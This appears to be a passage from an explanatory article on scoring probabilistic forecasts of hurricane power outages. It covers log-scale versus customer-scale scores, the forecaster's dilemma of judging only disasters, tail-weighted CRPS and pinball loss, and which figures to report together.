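The score is proper both in customers and on the log scale, since taking logarithms preserves quantiles. The two versions differ only in which mistakes they penalize more. A state that sends out crews should use the score in customers, since its costs grow with the number of people without power. A researcher who wants to know whether a model captures the effects of wind and trees everywhere might prefer the log scale, where one city's errors don't outweigh those of fifty villages.

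Bracher and colleagues favor scoring in the original units because they think a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur. The same argument applies to outage forecasts if they are used for preparation. Coleman and colleagues published errors and interval widths only on the log scale, so readers cannot tell from their results how many customers the forecasts would have left without help.

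The log scale also gives more weight to unexpectedly mild outcomes. With correct 80% intervals in the county example, outcomes below the 10th percentile account for less than 2% of the penalties when the score is in customers, but half on the log scale. Counties with no outages add another distortion, because forecasters usually add one before taking the logarithm. This makes the step from 0 to 9 customers as large as the step from 9,999 to 99,999.

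Reporting each storm's average score separately is a better way to keep one storm from obscuring results from the others. Readers can then see whether a model scored best in every storm or only in Sandy.

### Judging only the disasters

Comparing forecasters only on the worst events, as people do when they ask after a disaster whether anyone predicted it, favors whoever always predicts the worst. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simulation of 10,000 cases. The outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can foresee, with a variance of one third, and a part that nobody can foresee, with a variance of two thirds.

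The comparison covers three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knows the foreseeable part of the outcome and gives the correct distribution around it. The uninformed forecaster always gives the same bell curve, which is the overall distribution of outcomes. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to every forecast. Lower scores in the table are better.

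| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

Over all cases, the extremist forecaster is by far the worst. Among the top 5% of outcomes, it beats the perfect forecaster on both measures, so switching from a point forecast to a whole distribution does not prevent this.

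A yes-or-no forecast shows how scoring only the disasters can favor exaggerated forecasts. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. An honest forecaster says 10% and an alarmist says 90%. Over all such storms, the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the honest forecaster and 0.73 for the alarmist. If a review covers only the storms that became disasters, the scores are 0.81 and 0.01. The alarmist scores better because the review leaves out the nine in ten storms that did not become disasters.

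Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011, and Lerch and colleagues also explain, that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome changes the best forecast. Forecasters then get the best expected score by multiplying their true distribution by the same weight. If the weight is 1 for disasters and 0 otherwise, their best strategy is to forecast disaster with certainty.

Forecasters can face serious consequences. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

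The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scores best even among the extremes when most of the variation is foreseeable. Hurricane outages are hard to predict, as the wide intervals in earlier sections show, so reviews of outage forecasts are especially prone to this problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and asks why the forecast was too low. Sorting cases by outcome produces the same bias, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The tests of AI models on record-breaking weather and the plot of wildfire errors against true duration both sorted cases this way.

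A calibration check remains valid when cases are selected by their forecasts. For example, a utility can take all the counties where the predicted 90th percentile was above 50,000 customers and check whether about 10% of the outcomes exceeded their predicted percentiles. It can also select storms by anything known before landfall, such as forecast wind speed, but selecting them by the damage they did biases the check.

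### Scores that focus on the tail

A planner who cares mainly about severe events can still use a proper score that concentrates on them. The threshold-weighted CRPS applies the weight to the thresholds z instead of the outcome:

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

With w(z) equal to 1 above some level r and 0 below it, the score adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above r. It counts every case, including those without extreme outcomes, so an alarmist who puts a high probability on more than 100,000 outages is penalized each time the storm turns out mild. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with r at the 95th percentile, this score was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the uninformed one and 0.575 for the extremist, which restores the correct ranking.

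The weighted score barely separates the perfect forecaster from the uninformed one, but the ordinary CRPS separates them clearly (0.46 against 0.57). With few storms, such a small difference would be hard to detect. Lerch and colleagues checked this by simulating tests to tell a bell curve from a distribution with heavier tails, using samples expected to contain about five cases beyond the threshold. Weighted scores gave no general advantage, and for extreme thresholds the unweighted logarithmic score detected the difference far more often.

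The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains part of the result. When one of the two candidate distributions is true, the most powerful test compares the probabilities that the two gave to all the data, and a test based on the logarithmic score does nearly that. With real data, no candidate is exactly true, so the advantage may shrink. Still, a tail-weighted score removes the incentive to exaggerate but adds no information about rare events. It also ignores everything below the threshold r, so two forecasts that agree above r get the same score however much they differ below it. A forecaster should report it beside the ordinary CRPS.

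For quantile forecasts, the equivalent is to average the pinball loss over high levels only. Zens and Bijak (2026) do this for levels from 0.90 to 0.999 in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, which compares 57 models on 100 one-month-ahead forecasts for each of the 27 EU countries. Their problem resembles a storm planner's, since having too few reception places causes a crisis, while having too many costs some money.

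The model with the best CRPS for a country also had the lowest pinball loss at the 95th percentile in only seven of the 27 countries. Compared with a simple benchmark, the best model for each country lowered CRPS by about 10% on average, the 95th-percentile loss by about 25% and the upper-tail score by about 23%. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Zens and Bijak chose each best model using the same 100 months on which they measured its gain. With 57 similar candidates, some of the switching between best models must also be due to chance. But a planner who looked only at CRPS would miss that the gain was more than twice as large in the tail as in the whole distribution.

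### What to report together

No single number answers every question about an interval forecast, but a short set of figures covers most of them:

- The average interval score for each storm, in customers, split into the width, the penalty for outcomes above the interval and the penalty for outcomes below it. In the county example, correct 80% intervals average about 94,700, of which 44,400 is width, 49,500 comes from outcomes above and 800 from outcomes below.
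- Coverage at each end separately. An 80% interval can cover exactly 80% of outcomes while all the misses are above it, and a planner who uses the upper end would then face a shortage twice as often as expected.
- The pinball loss at the quantile that the planner will use, and a tail-weighted score if rare disasters drive the decision.
- CRPS or the weighted interval score, if the forecaster gives more than one interval.
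- The same scores for a simple baseline, such as the quantiles of past outages in each county. An interval score of 94,700 customers means nothing until a reader knows what a forecaster with no model would have scored.

Coverage can be misleading when many outcomes are zero. If a county has a 5% chance of an outage, its correct 90th percentile is zero, and 95% of outcomes are at or below it. Zens and Bijak count an outcome equal to the predicted quantile as half covered, which works well when ties are rare but would give 47.5% here. Neither figure matches the target of 90%, even though the forecast is correct. For such counties, forecasters should instead check the predicted chance of an outage and calculate coverage only where the predicted upper end is above zero. This is safe because it selects cases by the forecast, not the outcome.

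Forecasters should also choose the scores before they see the results. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, scored the same fire maps from 11 models under three rules for what counts as a hit. One model ranked first when a predicted fire had to be in exactly the right place at the right time, but sixth under the loosest rule. Another rose from ninth to second, so someone who picked the rule afterwards could have made either model look good.

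Finally, a small number of storms limits how confidently any score can be used to compare models. Bracher and colleagues point out that the usual statistical test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension to many locations at once, and hundreds of counties in one hurricane are far from independent. A simple alternative is to count the storms in which each model had the better average score. If two models are equally good, one or the other will score better in at least five of six storms about 22% of the time, so a five-to-one result is weak evidence that one model is better.
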